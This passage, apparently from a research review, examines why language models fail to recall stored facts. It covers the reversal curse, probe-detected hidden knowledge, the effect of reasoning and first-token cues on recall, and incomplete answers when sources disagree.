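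Reversed questions account for much of the gap, so the conclusion about recall depends partly on why models fail them. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on invented facts such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the description always came before the name in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names.

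In another set of facts, the name came before the description. When Berglund and colleagues then gave the model a description, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training material. This suggests that training never built the link from description to name. Language models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure was not one of logic. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the right answer still usually ranked first among similar answers when new facts made old ones harder to retrieve.

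Later experiments also support the idea of a missing link. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which can enable them to answer reversed questions. This worked only if training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. Otherwise, accuracy on reversed questions was zero on all three datasets. Even in models that could answer in both directions, the internal activity for a fact was very different from that for its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions separately, although their linear probe could have missed a more complicated connection. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made accuracy almost equal in the two directions.

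Calderon and colleagues interpret their results as a failure of recall because nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones in the multiple-choice test. But a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question with only the forward link. For example, one question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, with the options Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can recall each band's bassist can find the answer without any link from Paterson to the band. It can also rule out Friends Again, because the question mentions it.

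Reasoning might help in the same way. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap from 9 points to 2. A model that lists Glasgow bands and then recalls their members could identify Love and Money through the forward link. The encoding tests can't settle this, because both require the model to name the bassist rather than the band.

Real facts are hard to use as evidence for either reading, because outsiders don't know which orders the training text contained. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities that Berglund and colleagues asked about, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. According to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), web text probably contains the most common facts in both orders. A model that answers a reversed question may therefore have learned the reverse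 statement separately. Another difficulty is that swapping the two items in a statement does not always give a valid inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, many films may have premiered at the same festival, so WikiProfile adds the director's name to one such question.

When a model is taught invented facts in only one order, the evidence suggests that it never learns the reverse link. A model trained on web text may fail some reversed questions for the same reason, and others because it can't recall a link it has stored.

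### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

When a model's weights are public, researchers can compare its answers with its internal activity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If none of the samples matched the reference answer, they added that answer to the sampled ones.

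They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

knowledge = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

They calculated this score from the model's outputs, using either the probability of generating each answer or the probability of labeling it true when prompted. They also calculated it from a linear probe that predicted from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. Knowledge is hidden if the probe ranks the answers better than any measure based on outputs.

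One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. One model's list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the model's own judgements ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

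On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based measure, with gains ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model never produced a correct one in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The probe was trained on other questions, so it can't have learned these answers from its own training. But it may have learned to recognise plausible answers, and it is easy to guess from the name that Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58. A model that had never encountered the B58 might rank the answers equally well, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test such a model as a control.

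### Why reasoning brings back simple facts

Reasoning helps a surprising amount with questions that need no calculation, such as who played bass in a band. Calderon and colleagues found that it made right answers more consistent in models trained to reason, which suggests that it does more than vary the answers so that a right one turns up more often. Gemma 3, which they only prompted to reason step by step, gave right answers less consistently.

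They also found that reasoning recovered fewer than 20% of the facts a model had not encoded, compared with 40–65% of those it had. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored. But Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts, and these may have been harder both to remember and to work out.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. To see whether the extra computation alone helps, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On a set of 1,000 difficult questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Using the sentence only once helped less. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 words or word pieces of filler and never matched that of real reasoning.

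The other explanation is that reasoning helps a model recall an answer by first producing related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the prompt with reasoning turned off. This short list restored most of the benefit of reasoning. The facts may have served as cues, like the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, except that the model produced them itself. When the model invented some of these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

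Related facts can also narrow down a guess, so the experiment doesn't fully separate remembering from working something out. The main measure also rewards a model for guessing widely, which worsens this problem, because it counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right.

A fact that a model fails to recall with reasoning may still be accessible. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models do not, by default, reason as well as they can on recall questions, and that further training can improve their reasoning.

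### Giving away the start of the answer

A much smaller cue can also help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer and let them complete it. On English questions with answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Giving the models a random token instead lowered accuracy.

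The cue itself may give away information about the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with its own cue and with its partner's. They matched the cues by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions where the correct opening was not among the model's most probable candidates.

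Four models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a model either recognised the right start or had no preference, it recognised the start in about 20–33% of cases. It may have stored the answer less often than that, because a model that knew only that a singer was Spanish might prefer a Spanish-looking name. The control therefore shows that the models often had some relevant knowledge, but many of the corrected answers could still be good guesses.

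### Profiles without a training history

A profile describes a model at one moment, so it doesn't show how a failure arose. A model with a recall failure may once have been able to recall the fact, before later training hid it, as in spurious forgetting. Or it may never have stored the fact in a form that it could use without the article. It might have memorised the sentence about Love and Money as a string of words, much as the edited DeepSeek-R1 model in ForgetBench learned to answer one wording of a question but failed on others. Similarly, a model with an encoding failure may have lost the fact or never learned it.

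A developer with saved copies from different stages of training could ask each copy the same ten questions. If an earlier copy could correctly answer questions about a fact that the final model can only complete in context, later training made the fact less accessible. If no copy could answer them, the fact was probably never accessible, although it might have been briefly accessible between two saved copies. Calderon and colleagues could not make this comparison for the commercial models in their study.

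### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the WikiProfile study on models released in the second half of 2026, although profiling a leading model costs only about $500. The figures of 95–98% and 26–34% therefore describe an earlier generation that includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

The closest recent evidence comes from Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026). In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, they tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. To find facts on which sources disagree, they searched web pages that a quality filter had rejected. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The final set had 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers.

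The strongest models gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong one, to about 97–98% of the questions. But Kimi K3 gave all the documented answers to only 52% of them, the highest share, and GPT-5.6 Sol to 45%. Pan and colleagues describe this as incomplete memory. They did not separately test whether the models had stored the answers, so a model that left one out may never have stored it or may have failed to recall it. It may also have treated 27 August as a mistake, particularly as the question asked for a single "birth date". Models gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the less common account, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because repetition could make an answer better stored, easier to recall and more credible.
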